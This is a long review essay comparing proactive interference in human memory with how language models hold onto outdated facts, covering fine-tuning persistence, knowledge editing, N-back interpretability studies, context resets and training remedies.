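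The old answer's strength may not be the only cause. Suppose developers train a model on the false claim that ice sinks in water. The model has also learned about icebergs, frozen ponds and drinks with ice in them, all of which count against the claim. When asked to check its answer, it can infer that the claim is false without recalling the sentence "ice floats". A false date for a minor battle conflicts with far less of what the model has learned. Researchers could separate the effect of this conflict from that of the old answer's strength by choosing facts that fit equally well with the model's other knowledge but differ in how often the true version appeared in its training.

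### What a controlled test would look like

Ash and Adams, Nikishin and colleagues, and Dohare and colleagues all compared previously trained networks with fresh ones, but the earlier training taught no answers that later became wrong. The studies of elasticity and implanted facts did replace old answers, but they included no matching model that had never learned those answers. They show that changes made by training can be fragile, and that in some cases models move back towards their pretrained behaviour, but they do not show that the old learning was the cause.

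An experiment with invented facts could test whether an old answer slows the learning of a new one. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that the fictional city of Velm has a mayor called Arlen, and give another copy the same amount of training about a different city. They would then teach both copies that Velm's mayor is called Brisa. If the first copy needed more training steps to learn this, the old answer slowed it down.

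Once both copies answered "Brisa" every time, they would train on unrelated text. If the first then answered "Arlen" 20% of the time and the second never did, the first would have reverted to the old answer. If both instead gave random names in place of "Brisa" equally often, they would only have forgotten the new answer. Repeating the experiment with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples of the old answer, while keeping the number of new examples constant, would show how much the old answer's strength matters.

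## Evidence from inside the model: is the new answer missing or outcompeted?

A model's output rarely shows whether the model failed to retrieve the new answer or retrieved it but still gave the old one. With open models, researchers can examine the calculations that produced the output.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains several attention heads, which score the earlier text separately and each produce their own output.

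To find out what the activations contain, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does with an intervention, in which they alter the activations while the model runs and see whether its answer changes.

### Finding the right letter and misreading it

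In the N-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter N places earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of K, R, T, R is a match. The last letter of R, K, T, R is not, because the letter two places earlier is K. The R three places earlier is a lure, a repeat at the wrong distance that tempts people to say yes.

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave the task to 15 open models with between 70 million and 14 billion weights. The prompt included three solved sequences and the correct answers to all earlier letters, so the models could not build on their own mistakes. Gong measured sensitivity, or d′, which is the gap between a model's average response to matches and to non-matches, divided by the spread of those responses, and is zero at chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 in 1-back to 0.91 in 4-back. In 2-back,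 the typical model accepted 79% of lures right next to the target as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

Attention might cause these errors. It divides a fixed total among all the earlier positions, so a neighbour that scores almost as high as the target reduces the target's share. Gong and Zhang suggested in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) that this mechanism limits working memory in language models. Alternatively, attention may find the target, but the content of other letters still affects the decision.

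Misplaced attention seems to explain few of the cases where a model misses a true match. Gong tracked the five attention heads that mattered most for the task. In the median model, they attended to the wrong place on only 16% of misses in 2-back and 7% in 3-back. On most of the other misses, either the heads' output already pointed to the wrong answer, or it pointed to the right one and later layers lost it.

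Gong's claim that attention is on target for most misses fits the medians but not Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model. In that model, the five measured heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses in 2-back and 51% in 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so other heads may have found the target.

When models wrongly labelled a lure as a match, the heads had nearly always attended to the lure, because they attend to earlier occurrences of the current letter and a lure is one. A correct answer also depends on how far back the letter occurred. In both 2-back and 3-back, a probe could separate true matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers barely separated them. In 2-back, the probe correctly classified 95% of the lures that the typical model got wrong.

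The information was therefore present, but this does not prove that other letters outcompeted it. Gong trained the probe specifically to separate matches from lures, whereas the models had only an instruction and three solved sequences to learn from. The models may not have learned to use the information.

### Sharper attention or weaker competitors

Interventions give stronger evidence. Gong sharpened attention by exaggerating the differences between attention scores. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the target and 20% to one competitor, Gong's setting would change this to about 89% and 11%. In a separate test, Gong found the parts of the activations that encode which letter appeared and removed half of that content from every earlier letter except the target.

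| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen attention in the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the letter content of everything except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove random content of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content (2-back and 3-back only) | −1.54 |

Halving the competing content helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Gong explains the difference from sharpening with a formula. Leaving out the extra push that lures give towards "match", it is:

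d′ = signal ÷ √(*D* + *Z*)

Here *D* is the variance that other letters add to the decision and *Z* is the variance from everything else. If the signal is 2, *D* is 3 and *Z* is 1, then d′ is 1. Halving the other letters' content cuts *D* to a quarter, or 0.75, and raises d′ to about 1.5. Sharpening a head that already attends mostly to the target removes only the small part of *D* that comes through that head. The formula does not explain why removing all the competing content helped less than removing half.

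These results favour the explanation that interference occurs at readout, the step at which a model turns what it has found into an answer. If the models had been unable to locate the target, sharper attention should have helped much more.

However, halving the other letters' content also makes the target easier to locate. The heads attend to earlier letters that match the current one, so they should attend less to a weakened lure. Most of the gain came from a drop in false alarms, from 23% to 9% in 2-back and 3-back, and the heads had usually attended to the lure on those errors. The intervention shows that competing letters cause errors, but not exactly where in the process. It also can't be used as a remedy, because the researcher has to know which letter is the target.

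*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already reported signs of interference. The models did worse as the load increased, and their errors were biased towards recent items. They stored several items in overlapping patterns of activity, so recalling one correctly depended on suppressing the rest. Performance improved when the researchers suppressed some of the content. Gong repeated a version of that intervention and found a median gain of 0.11, about a fifth of the gain from halving the content of every competitor. Both studies therefore indicate that competitors affect recall, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on what the researcher removes.

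*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* also attributes the interference to attention, but bases this only on the models' answers. With 200 or more values per label, accuracy on the latest values was above 85% in some sessions and below 5% in others. Chattaraj and Raj interpret this as a winner-take-all contest in which attention settles on either early or late text.

If the latest value competed with older ones separately for each of the 46 labels in a session, with even odds of winning, nearly all sessions would score between about 35% and 65%. The swings to near 0% or 100% suggest instead that something affects the whole session, such as how the model reads the question. Researchers could test this on open models by checking whether the model attends to the latest value when it gives an old one.

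### What N-back leaves out

No letter in N-back becomes outdated, so the task does not test whether a model can replace an old rule. It also mixes two directions of interference, which Gong reports together. In 2-back, a lure three places back appeared before the target and interferes proactively, while a lure one place back appeared after it and interferes retroactively. Streams in which new values replace old ones, like those in *Unable to Forget*, would test proactive interference better, and researchers could use the same probes and interventions on them.

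The models were also small by current standards, and they had to answer without written reasoning. Weakening competitors tended to help the larger models more (in 3-back, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's d′ from 1.60 to 3.38), but we can't assume that this trend continues in models many times larger.

People also do worse as N grows and fall for lures, but similar errors do not imply a shared mechanism. Gong's network with a single attention layer also got worse as N grew, but for a different reason. Its output is a weighted average of letters, and an average with fixed weights cannot show whether two letters are the same. Adding a second layer removed the decline, because the network could then bring the two letters together and compare them. Xiong and colleagues likewise trained a two-layer network to do the task perfectly. Since the basic design can solve the task, the errors of pretrained models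 seem to come from what they have learned.

### Old abilities beneath fine-tuning

When the old answer is in the weights, the equivalent question is whether fine-tuning removes it or only hides it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small networks that could count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string. They fine-tuned the networks to count *b* instead, sometimes using only strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. On those strings, a network could get every answer right by counting *a* and adding one.

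Many networks seem to have kept the old ability under a thin layer of change, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper". When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, switching off 5 to 15 internal units restored the ability to count *a*s, and performance on the new task fell. Probes could often still recover the number of *a*s from the activations.

Relearning was faster too. In the slowest case, a fine-tuned network needed about 3,000 steps to count *a* perfectly again, while a network that had only ever learned to count *b* needed at least 4,500, a saving of about a third by Ebbinghaus's measure.

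These experiments made a wrapper unusually easy to learn, because a shortcut based on the old skill worked on the training strings. Higher learning rates changed the networks more deeply. The prompt also named the letter to count, so the old and new answers did not compete for the same cue.

A second experiment more closely resembled replacing a habit. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned them to avoid twists. They then trained the models to write twists again and compared them with a control model that had never learned to write them. The table shows how often the control and the two fine-tuned models that started at the same level wrote stories with a twist.

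| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% |
| Fine-tuned, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% |

The control makes this good evidence that the old ability had survived. The exact percentages are less reliable because nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the researchers scored very few stories. The old ability's survival also doesn't prove interference by itself.

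### Edited facts that come back

Knowledge editing replaces a fact by directly changing a small part of a model's weights. In one example from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 3 8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The edited model named Trump when asked directly, but went back to Biden when the prompt began with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Xie and colleagues call this superficial editing.

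They tested seven editing methods with three kinds of added text: a question like the one about Biden, a short encyclopedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times. On one set of facts, Llama returned to the old answer in 29 to 73% of cases, depending on the method and the added text. The researchers had kept only facts for which the old answer came back in trial runs with at least one of three editing methods, so these figures do not show how often edits fail in general.

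All three kinds of text also named the old answer, so the model may have copied it from the prompt instead of recalling it from its weights. A useful control would replace the old answer in the text with another wrong name. If the model gave that name just as often, the old fact would not be responsible.

The same doubt applies to Xie and colleagues' findings inside the models. Some attention heads in later layers carried the old answer, but this would also be true if they were copying it from the prompt. Disabling those heads in one edited Llama model lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new one's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so these heads were only part of the cause.

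Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoided the copying problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. They looked for a single set of weights that they could switch off to undo many different edits. In three models with up to 7 billion weights, switching off 4.5 to 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the old answer more likely than the new one again for 68 to 82% of the test facts. They had chosen these weights using other facts, so the old answers must have come from the model.

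The edits seem to have worked by making the new answer very strong. After one kind of edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the unedited model had given the original answers only 0.045. Holmov and colleagues found that later layers then attended too strongly to the edited signal. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) similarly found in *The Anatomy of an Edit* that attention in the middle and later layers promotes the new fact, while other parts of the network help suppress the old one. This fits the competition account, in which the old answer remains in the model but a stronger one outcompetes it.

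Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers without changing the edited weights. They trained an extra piece of input on one set of edited facts and tested it on others. Across three models and five editing methods, the added input restored about 80% of the original answers. Developers who edit a model to remove personal information therefore can't assume that the information is gone.

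However, the experiments with implanted facts showed that editing is a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning. Editing changes only one or a few layers, and a model may store the same fact in several places.

Old answers also do not always return when new ones disappear. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested edited models after further fine-tuning. One edit had replaced "Paris" with "Philadelphia". When further training erased "Philadelphia", the model answered "London". Edits to common words such as "English" and "piano" tended to last, while edits to rare words such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi, tended to disappear. These are selected examples rather than a count, but they suggest that a new answer may lose to whatever similar word the model has seen most often, even if that word was never the right answer.

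## Remedies that change the context: boundaries, warnings and deliberate forgetting

People can recover from proactive interference while the old answer is still in memory. A change of topic or an instruction to forget what they have just learned may be enough. Researchers have tried similar measures on language models by changing the prompt, and one has built a small network that learns to discount outdated text.

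### A change of category or setting

Delos Wickens and his colleagues gave people several short lists of the same kind and then one of a different kind. Recall fell with each similar list and rose again after the change. *Pupil dilation tracks the dynamics of mnemonic interference resolution* reports a recent version in which 30 people learned lists of three words. After three lists from one category, they recalled an average of 1.85 words from a fourth list in the same category, but 2.45 from a fourth list in a new category.

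The recovery is larger when the new material differs more from the old. Kliegl and Bäuml describe a 1976 experiment in which Wickens's group found more recovery after a switch from fruits to professions than from fruits to vegetables. In 1970, Wickens also reported recovery when the words changed language, or when people heard the new words after reading the earlier ones.

The new category seems to help during recall, by narrowing the search. In 1993 Wixted and Rohrer told people the name of a subcategory only after they had studied the words, and recall was still better and faster. Renewed attention is a less likely explanation. In a 1975 study, people's pupils shrank as similar lists accumulated, which suggests fading attention, but their pupils did not widen again when the category changed. *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?* also concludes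 that people use the type of material to exclude earlier lists, and that most of the interference comes from the last three or four lists.

The equivalent test for a model would give a label a long series of painters and then, say, a kitchen tool. Wang and Sun drew all of a label's values from one category, so they did not test this. In *Unable to Forget*, they tried to mark a boundary between old updates and new ones. In one version, they added a sentence saying that the stream had ended and a new session was starting, but this barely improved accuracy.

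Inserting a fake exchange partway through the updates worked much better. Wang and Sun added a question asking for all the current values and a made-up reply from the assistant, then gave the remaining updates in a new user message. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 values per label as it normally was at 30 to 45. The reset helped every model they tested, but accuracy still fell as the number of values grew.

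Both versions included a message that the earlier material was finished, so the message alone cannot explain the difference. Chat models learn in fine-tuning that a new user turn often brings a new request, and the fake exchange may have worked by imitating this pattern. But it also contained a completed test and invented answers. Trying each part separately would show which mattered.

The reset was also far from complete. Wang and Sun placed it 120 updates before the final question. If those updates covered all 46 labels, each label had fewer than three values on average after the reset, and a model that ignored everything earlier should have done almost as well as it does with three values. It would still have made a few mistakes, because in a randomly ordered stream about three of the 46 labels would not appear again after the reset.

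Experiments that change people's surroundings match the fake conversation more closely than Wickens's do, because they keep the type of material the same. In 1968 Dallett and Wilcox had some people learn one list in an ordinary laboratory and another in a box with flashing red and green lights. These people recalled the second list better than people who had learned both in the same place. Even imagining a childhood home between learning two lists can help. Bäuml and Kliegl (2013), in *The critical role of retrieval processes in release from proactive interference*, found that this removed only part of the interference, since recall was still worse than among people who had learned no earlier list.

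### Instructions to forget

In 1968 Robert Bjork and his colleagues showed that telling people to forget earlier material improves their memory for what comes next. In the usual experiment, people study one list, are told they can forget it, and then study another. They later recall less of the first list and more of the second than people told to remember both. According to Kliegl and Bäuml, they often recall as much of the second list as people who never saw the first, and just as quickly.

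Festini and Reuter-Lorenz (2014) tested whether this also works over a few seconds. On each trial, 30 students saw two sets of three words for three seconds, followed by a cue showing which set to forget. Three seconds later, they saw a single word and had to say whether it belonged to the set they were remembering. Sometimes the word came from the previous trial, so the correct answer was no.

| Average time to answer "no" correctly | First experiment | Second experiment |
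|---|---|---|
| New word | 831 ms | 803 ms |
| Word they had to remember on the previous trial | 912 ms | 838 ms |
| Word they had to forget on the previous trial | 848 ms | 801 ms |

Words the students had tried to remember slowed them down on the next trial, while words they had tried to forget caused almost no delay. The second experiment used 30 new people and a longer pause before the cue, so they could not wait for it before storing the words. The results were similar, though the delay for remembered words relative to new words was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

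In a surprise test at the end of the first experiment, the students recognised 57% of the words they had tried to remember and 29% of those they had tried to forget. Festini and Reuter-Lorenz conclude that the instruction to forget weakened the memories. The students may instead have linked the words they had tried to forget to the answer "no", but this would not easily explain why they later failed to recognise so many of them.

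The instruction probably needs to be specific. In a 2009 study, Berman and colleagues told people at the start to ignore each set of words once its trial was over, and interference did not fall. People had no reason to keep those words anyway, so the advice may have added nothing. General effort does not seem to be enough either. *Spontaneous Mnemonic Strategy Use Under Proactive Interference Is Related to Better Recall* reports that people who used their own memory strategies recalled more words, but that interference still built up.

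Wang and Sun told models to forget all previous updates to a label, such as visual art. The instruction came late in the stream, just before a new value for that label. With 100 values per label, it improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Telling models to pay close attention to the updates that followed did not help much either.

The instruction did change which mistakes the models made, as they now tended to return values from just before the point where it appeared. Labels without a forget instruction did not show this pattern, so the wording or position of the instruction must have caused it. Perhaps repeating the label's name in the instruction draws attention to the old values beside it. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in conversations, where mentioning an outdated preference shortly before the question made Qwen2.5-7B more likely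 to return to it.

A person who learns that a list no longer matters can stop rehearsing it, which weakens the memory. A language model can't weaken its internal records of the old values, because it calculates the record of each piece of text only from that text and whatever came before it. An instruction to forget comes later, so it can only affect how much the model uses those records afterwards, and models seem to have trouble with that step.

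If this explanation is right, a warning placed before the old values should work better than one placed after them. Developers could test this when they know in advance that some material will expire. For example, they could begin a price list with a note that the prices apply only until the next list.

### Warnings and checks

Luchins's warning, "Don't be blind", helped many people find the shortcut in his water-jar problems, even though it did not mention one.

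A warning helps less when the difficulty is retrieval. Wang and Sun also prompted models to first work out which part of the text mattered. The models correctly stated that the answers were at the very end, but retrieved them no more accurately than before, and GPT-4.1 mini became less accurate. The hints that Jang and colleagues added to altered maths problems worked somewhat better, perhaps because the model had to choose a method instead of finding one value among hundreds.

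The first word of a response can change how a model approaches a problem. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, studied small models trained on the written reasoning of larger DeepSeek models. When the researchers made a response begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the models usually wrote longer answers, checked their work and went back over earlier steps, but when it began with "To", they tended to go straight to an answer.

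The extra checking helped with problems such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the correct answer is 12, not the familiar 9. The models normally answered these problems directly, and starting with "Okay" improved their performance by up to 60%. But on easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, they did better with short answers, and the checking they tended to do by default made them less accurate. A permanent instruction to double-check everything could therefore create new errors while preventing others.

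Like Luchins's warning, the word "Okay" contains no information about the solution. It seems to trigger a way of working that the model has already learned. Nguyen and colleagues found further evidence of unused abilities in two small models they had fine-tuned on maths problems. After long fine-tuning, the models were more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Starting each attempt with one of the eight most likely opening words recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the training had made some solutions rare without removing them. This method also worked better than making the output more random.

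A more elaborate approach forces the model to look for evidence against its first idea. Chen and colleagues built such an agent for medical diagnosis on Qwen3-32B. It first lists likely diseases and, separately, writes a neutral summary of the patient's symptoms and history. It then searches medical sources for findings that would distinguish the diseases and checks whether the patient has them. It also works out what findings each disease should produce and lowers the disease's score for any the patient lacks.

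The full version also draws on past cases. Chen and colleagues ran the agent on separate training cases, with GPT-5 correcting its mistakes, and stored the successful reasoning. The table shows how each version did on the paired cases, in which the second case changes the evidence that decided the first.

| Version | First case correct | Then: altered case correct | Then: first diagnosis repeated | Then: another disease |
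|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| With evidence checking | 55% | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| With checking and stored cases | 69% | 35% | 34% | 31% |

Checking the evidence made the model somewhat better at changing its diagnosis. The stored cases helped it diagnose many more of the first cases, but did not make it better at changing a correct first diagnosis when the evidence changed. It repeated that diagnosis even less often because it named some third disease more often. Because the full agent got so many more first cases right, it repeated the first diagnosis on 23% of all pairs, compared with 17% for Qwen3-32B alone.

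The improvement from checking may also come partly from the medical information the agent looked up. Giving Qwen3-32B the same information without making it test each diagnosis would be a useful comparison. Even with the full procedure, the agent reached the intended diagnosis on only about a third of the altered cases whose first version it had solved, so asking a model to look for contrary evidence does not ensure it will give that evidence enough weight.

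### A network that learns what to ignore

Prompts leave it to the model to ignore old text. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes changing the network itself. The design, called SleepGate, takes its name from the idea that sleep helps the brain clear away unneeded memories. It works on the cache, where a language model keeps its internal record of the text it has read so far. In its full form, the process has five steps:

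1. SleepGate gives each entry in the cache a signature, a list of numbers meant to represent what the entry is about. If a later entry has a very similar signature, it marks the earlier one as outdated.
2. It starts a "sleep" cycle when attention is spread unusually widely, when more than 40% of entries are marked as outdated, or after every 128 tokens.
3. During the cycle, it slightly weakens every entry according to its age.
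4. A small network, the forgetting gate, gives each entry a score from 0 to 1 for how much it is worth keeping.
5. Entries with high scores stay, those with middling scores merge into summaries, and those with low scores disappear.

The experiments used a gentler version that neither merged nor deleted anything. It multiplied the attention each entry would otherwise receive by the fifth power of its score, so an entry with a score of 0.5 kept 1/32 of its weight and one with a score of 0.01 kept a ten-billionth. It then rescaled the results to add up to one.

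Xie tested this on a network thousands of times smaller than most of the models Wang and Sun tested. The network had 793,000 weights, or 917,000 including SleepGate. It processed artificial symbols instead of words and tracked one label at a time.

| Values given to the label | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepGate: latest value | 82.5% | 99% | 99.5% | 97% | 73.5% | 30.5% | 16.5% |
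| SleepGate: an old value | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.5% | 23.5% | 55.5% | 62% |
| Standard network: latest value | 8% | 9% | 3.5% | 2% | 3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

SleepGate did very well with up to ten values, but the comparison with the standard network is a poor test of interference because the standard network had barely learned the task. It was right only 8% of the time even when the label had a single value and there was nothing to interfere. Both networks trained for the same number of rounds, but SleepGate's training also marked which entries were outdated and directly trained it to retrieve the current value. This extra training could explain much of its advantage. A standard network with the same training on retrieval would be a better control.

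The collapse beyond ten values is also hard to explain. Xie suggests that small amounts of attention to many outdated entries add up and overwhelm the current one. But if all 29 old entries had scores of 0.01, their combined weight would still be negligible. At 0.5, they would together receive nearly as much attention as a fully retained current entry that started with the same weight as each of them. The gate was therefore probably scoring many old entries too high, or the current one too low.

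Xie also proves that accuracy would not fall as updates accumulate if the gate caught nearly all outdated entries, but it apparently did not do so in the longer tests. SleepGate shows that a tiny network can learn to discount old values when a researcher labels them during training. Ordinary text is harder because a new statement may add to an earlier one about the same subject without replacing it. For example, a model should keep both "the meeting is in Room 4" and "the meeting starts at noon."

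### Deleting and summarising old text

A program can delete an old password from a model's context. If the model then reads the shortened text from the beginning, the old password cannot affect its answer. People cannot choose to erase a password from memory this completely. The students who had tried to forget words still recognised some of them later.

Removing entries from the cache is less thorough than rereading the text without them. The model calculated its records of later text while it could still attend to the old entries, so those records may contain traces of them. The full version of SleepGate would have this limitation because it would delete entries in place.

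Many current agents have to delete some of their context because long tasks fill it up. They may discard old search and command results, or replace a long history with a summary. A perfect summary could help a great deal. In Guo and colleagues' warehouse test, models that often failed with the full log answered every question correctly when given a list of each slot's final contents.

A program had worked out that list without mistakes, but an agent that summarizes the whole log itself may make the same errors it would have made in its answer. Updating the list every few operations should be easier, since fewer old values compete at each step. But if the agent records a parcel in the wrong slot and then deletes the log, it can no longer find the mistake.

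Deletion also removes information that may matter later. A customer who changes a delivery address might ask where the previous order went, and a programmer may need to know why the team abandoned an earlier design. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their fake conversation has this weakness too, since it makes the model discount everything before the boundary, including facts that have not changed. ICF-Bench would be a good test of methods for deleting or summarising text, because its dialogues require models to ignore some earlier information and still use the rest.

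One compromise is to move old text into a file that the agent can search. The context then contains only current values, but the history is still available. Old values can interfere again once the agent retrieves them, so each record in the file needs a date or a note showing what replaced it.

None of these methods changes the model's weights. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote outdated version numbers for GitHub Actions from memory, the numbers did not come from the prompt, so clearing the context would not have helped. Clearing the context can even bring back outdated behavior. If a prompt tells a coding assistant to use `numpy.histogram` because `scipy.histogram` no longer exists, and the assistant later deletes that notice to save space, it may return to the old function.

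## Remedies that change the learning: testing, contrast, spacing and resets

If a correction has to hold without a reminder in the prompt, developers need to train it into the model's weights. Psychologists have reduced proactive interference by changing how people study, for example by testing them between lists or helping them notice that an answer has changed. Some of these methods have plausible counterparts in model training. Developers can also use methods unavailable to teachers, such as resetting part of the model.

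### Testing between lists

In 2008 Szpunar, McDermott and Roediger had people study five lists of unrelated nouns. After each of the first four lists, one group did arithmetic for a minute and then recalled the list, while another group did arithmetic for two minutes. Everyone then recalled the fifth list. *The interim test effect* (Wissman, Rawson and Pyc, 2011) reports that the group tested on the earlier lists remembered 39% of the fifth list and the other group 19%. With related lists, the figures were 54% and 24%. Intrusions from earlier lists were rarer in the tested group, at 2% compared with 21%.

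Psychologists call this the forward testing effect. Spending more time on the earlier lists is not enough to produce it. Yang, Potts and Shanks (2018), in *Enhancing learning and retrieval of new information*, describe another of the 2008 experiments, in which people who restudied each list instead of recalling it did no better on the final list than people who had done arithmetic. *Retrieval Practice Enhances New Learning but does Not Affect Performance* reports a later experiment with three lists, in which people recalled 74% of the last list after being tested on the earlier ones and 52% after restudying them.

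Szpunar and colleagues thought that testing protected people from interference by helping them tell the lists apart. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, since studies that find better recall nearly always find fewer intrusions too. But testing might instead improve learning in some other way, with fewer intrusions as a side effect.

In *Does testing enhance new learning because it insulates against proactive interference?*, Ahn and Chan (2022) tried to separate the two explanations by varying the amount of interference. Everyone studied the same words from four categories, such as fruits and sports. Some people saw all the categories mixed in each of the first four lists, which lets interference build up, while others saw only one category per list. The fifth list was the same for everyone. If testing works by reducing interference, it should have helped the mixed-list group more,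 but it helped both groups about equally.

This is a better test than counting intrusions, but the fifth list mixed all four categories, so even people in the low-interference group had already studied other fruits and other sports. The first experiment also had only about 27 people in each condition, which is enough to detect a large benefit from testing but not a modest difference between two benefits.

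Experiments with longer texts support the same conclusion. Wissman and colleagues had students read an article in sections and found that recalling the earlier sections improved memory for the last one. Intrusions were uncommon even without the tests, so there was little interference to remove. In one experiment, they added a group that read only the last section and so had no earlier material to confuse with it. They concluded from this comparison that release from interference did not explain the benefit.

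Tests may help partly by keeping up people's effort. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could study each list for as long as they liked. They spent less time on each new list without tests, but kept up their study time with them. In another experiment, people tested during a recorded lecture took more notes and reported less mind-wandering.

Testing can reduce intrusions without improving recall. Sohlberg, Olsson and Gander (2021), in *The Effect of Forward Testing as a Function of Test Occasions*, compared testing with restudy in 94 people learning names for faces. The tested groups mistakenly gave fewer names from earlier lists, but remembered no more of the new ones. Sohlberg and colleagues also describe a case in which people tested on names and faces later learned less about the occupations of the people pictured than those who had restudied the names.

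Testing therefore helps people learn a series of lists, but it is less certain that it does so by reducing proactive interference. It is also unclear how long the protection lasts. According to Yang and colleagues, every study up to 2018 that measured this protection tested people within five minutes of the last list, but proactive interference usually grows over hours and days.

### What a test could change in a model

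Evaluating a model does not change its weights, so a model that has answered a thousand questions about Velm's old mayor is identical to one that has answered none. Evaluating a model between two rounds of fine-tuning therefore cannot make the second round more effective, unless the developers use the results to choose what to train on next.

Testing within a conversation is different because the questions and answers stay in the context. Wang and Sun made models more accurate with a fake exchange that looked much like a test between lists. But the model did not generate the reply attributed to it, so the benefit cannot have come from the model retrieving anything.

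To imitate the human experiment more closely, researchers could quiz one copy of a model on its old facts and train it on its own correct answers before teaching it the new ones. A second copy would repeat the original training on the old facts for the same number of steps, like the people who restudied. Under simple gradient learning, there is no reason to expect the first copy to do better, because both kinds of practice would strengthen the old answers, which should make them slower to replace.

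### Noticing that an answer has changed

People can learn to resist interference after experiencing it. In *Experience with proactive interference diminishes its effects* (Wahlheim and Jacoby, 2010), students learned pairs such as apple-core and then apple-worm. On the test, they saw "apple" with the fragment "_or_", which fitted both answers. After each response, the screen showed whether it was right. Students then repeated the task with new words.

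| Old answers given by mistake | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: changed pairs | 38% | 33% |
| Experiment 1: control pairs | 13% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: changed pairs | 27% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: control pairs | 10% | 12% |
| Experiment 3: changed pairs | 35% | 30% |
| Experiment 3: control pairs | 19% | 18% |

The control pairs had no earlier answer, so their errors show how often people guess the other word anyway. With those errors subtracted, the interference effect fell from 25 to 19 percentage points in the first experiment, from 17 to 7 in the second and from 16 to 12 in the third. In the first experiment, students remembered 97% of a sample of the old pairs in both rounds, so they had not simply paid less attention to them. Wahlheim and Jacoby conclude that students became aware of the problem and changed how they studied and recalled the words.

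A later study, *Remembering change* (Hertel, Wahlheim and colleagues, 2024), examined what happens when people remember that an answer changed. In it, 36 students learned word pairs such as porch-light, followed by porch-moth. This change is easy to connect because moths gather around a porch light. Other changes, such as porch-swing to porch-moth, had no obvious link. On the test, students tried to recall the later answer, said whether it had changed and, if so, tried to recall the earlier one.

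The table compares their odds of recalling the new word with their odds for control pairs that never changed. The last column shows the recall rate for new words that these odds would imply if people recalled half of the control words.

| | Odds relative to control | Recall if control recall were 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Linked words, old word also recalled | 7.02 | 88% |
| Unlinked words, old word also recalled | 2.20 | 69% |
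| Linked words, old word not recalled | 0.27 | 21% |
| Unlinked words, old word not recalled | 0.24 | 19% |

An old answer can therefore accompany much better or much worse memory for the new one. Some of this difference is probably not causal. A student who paid close attention to "porch" would be more likely to remember both words than one who was daydreaming. Counting every pair avoids this problem. Linked pairs still did better than the control (odds ratio 1.78), while unlinked pairs showed no reliable benefit or harm.

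Hertel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had to recall the old word while studying the new one remembered the new word better than control words. Reminding readers of a false headline when correcting it can also improve memory for the correction. But Cox and colleagues found that recalling the old answer can increase interference if people later forget that it changed.

The obvious counterpart in a model is to train it on statements that contain both answers, such as "`scipy.histogram` has been removed, so use `numpy.histogram`", instead of only on examples that use the new function. This might teach the model that the two answers belong to different periods, but it might also strengthen the old answer, because the model is learning to predict text that contains it.

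In prompts, statements saying that a new rule had replaced an old one often failed to stop models from using the old function, and mentioning an old answer sometimes made it more likely. But training on hundreds of such statements may not have the same effect as reading one in a prompt. To test this directly, researchers could teach one copy of a model only the new facts and another copy the old-to-new statements, using the same amount of text. They could then train both on unrelated material and see which reverted more. They could also ask each model what the new answers had replaced, to check whether models that know about the change revert less.

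### Practising rules in blocks or mixed together

People and networks can benefit from opposite schedules of practice. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2022) uses human data from a task about planting trees in two gardens. A tree's success depended on how leafy it was in the north garden, and on how many branches it had in the south garden. One group practised each garden in a long block, while another switched between them at random. Both groups then took a mixed test without feedback, and the blocked group did better.

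A standard network given a simplified version did the reverse. It learned both rules perfectly with mixed practice, but after blocked practice it applied the second rule to both tasks, even though its input still contained a signal identifying the task. The signal never changed within a block, so the network could succeed without using it.

Blocked practice is not always better for people. The earlier review by Flesch and colleagues cites evidence that varied practice helps people learn sports, foreign languages and the styles of painters. In the garden task, blocked practice helped people keep the two rules separate but did not make them better at judging leaves or branches.

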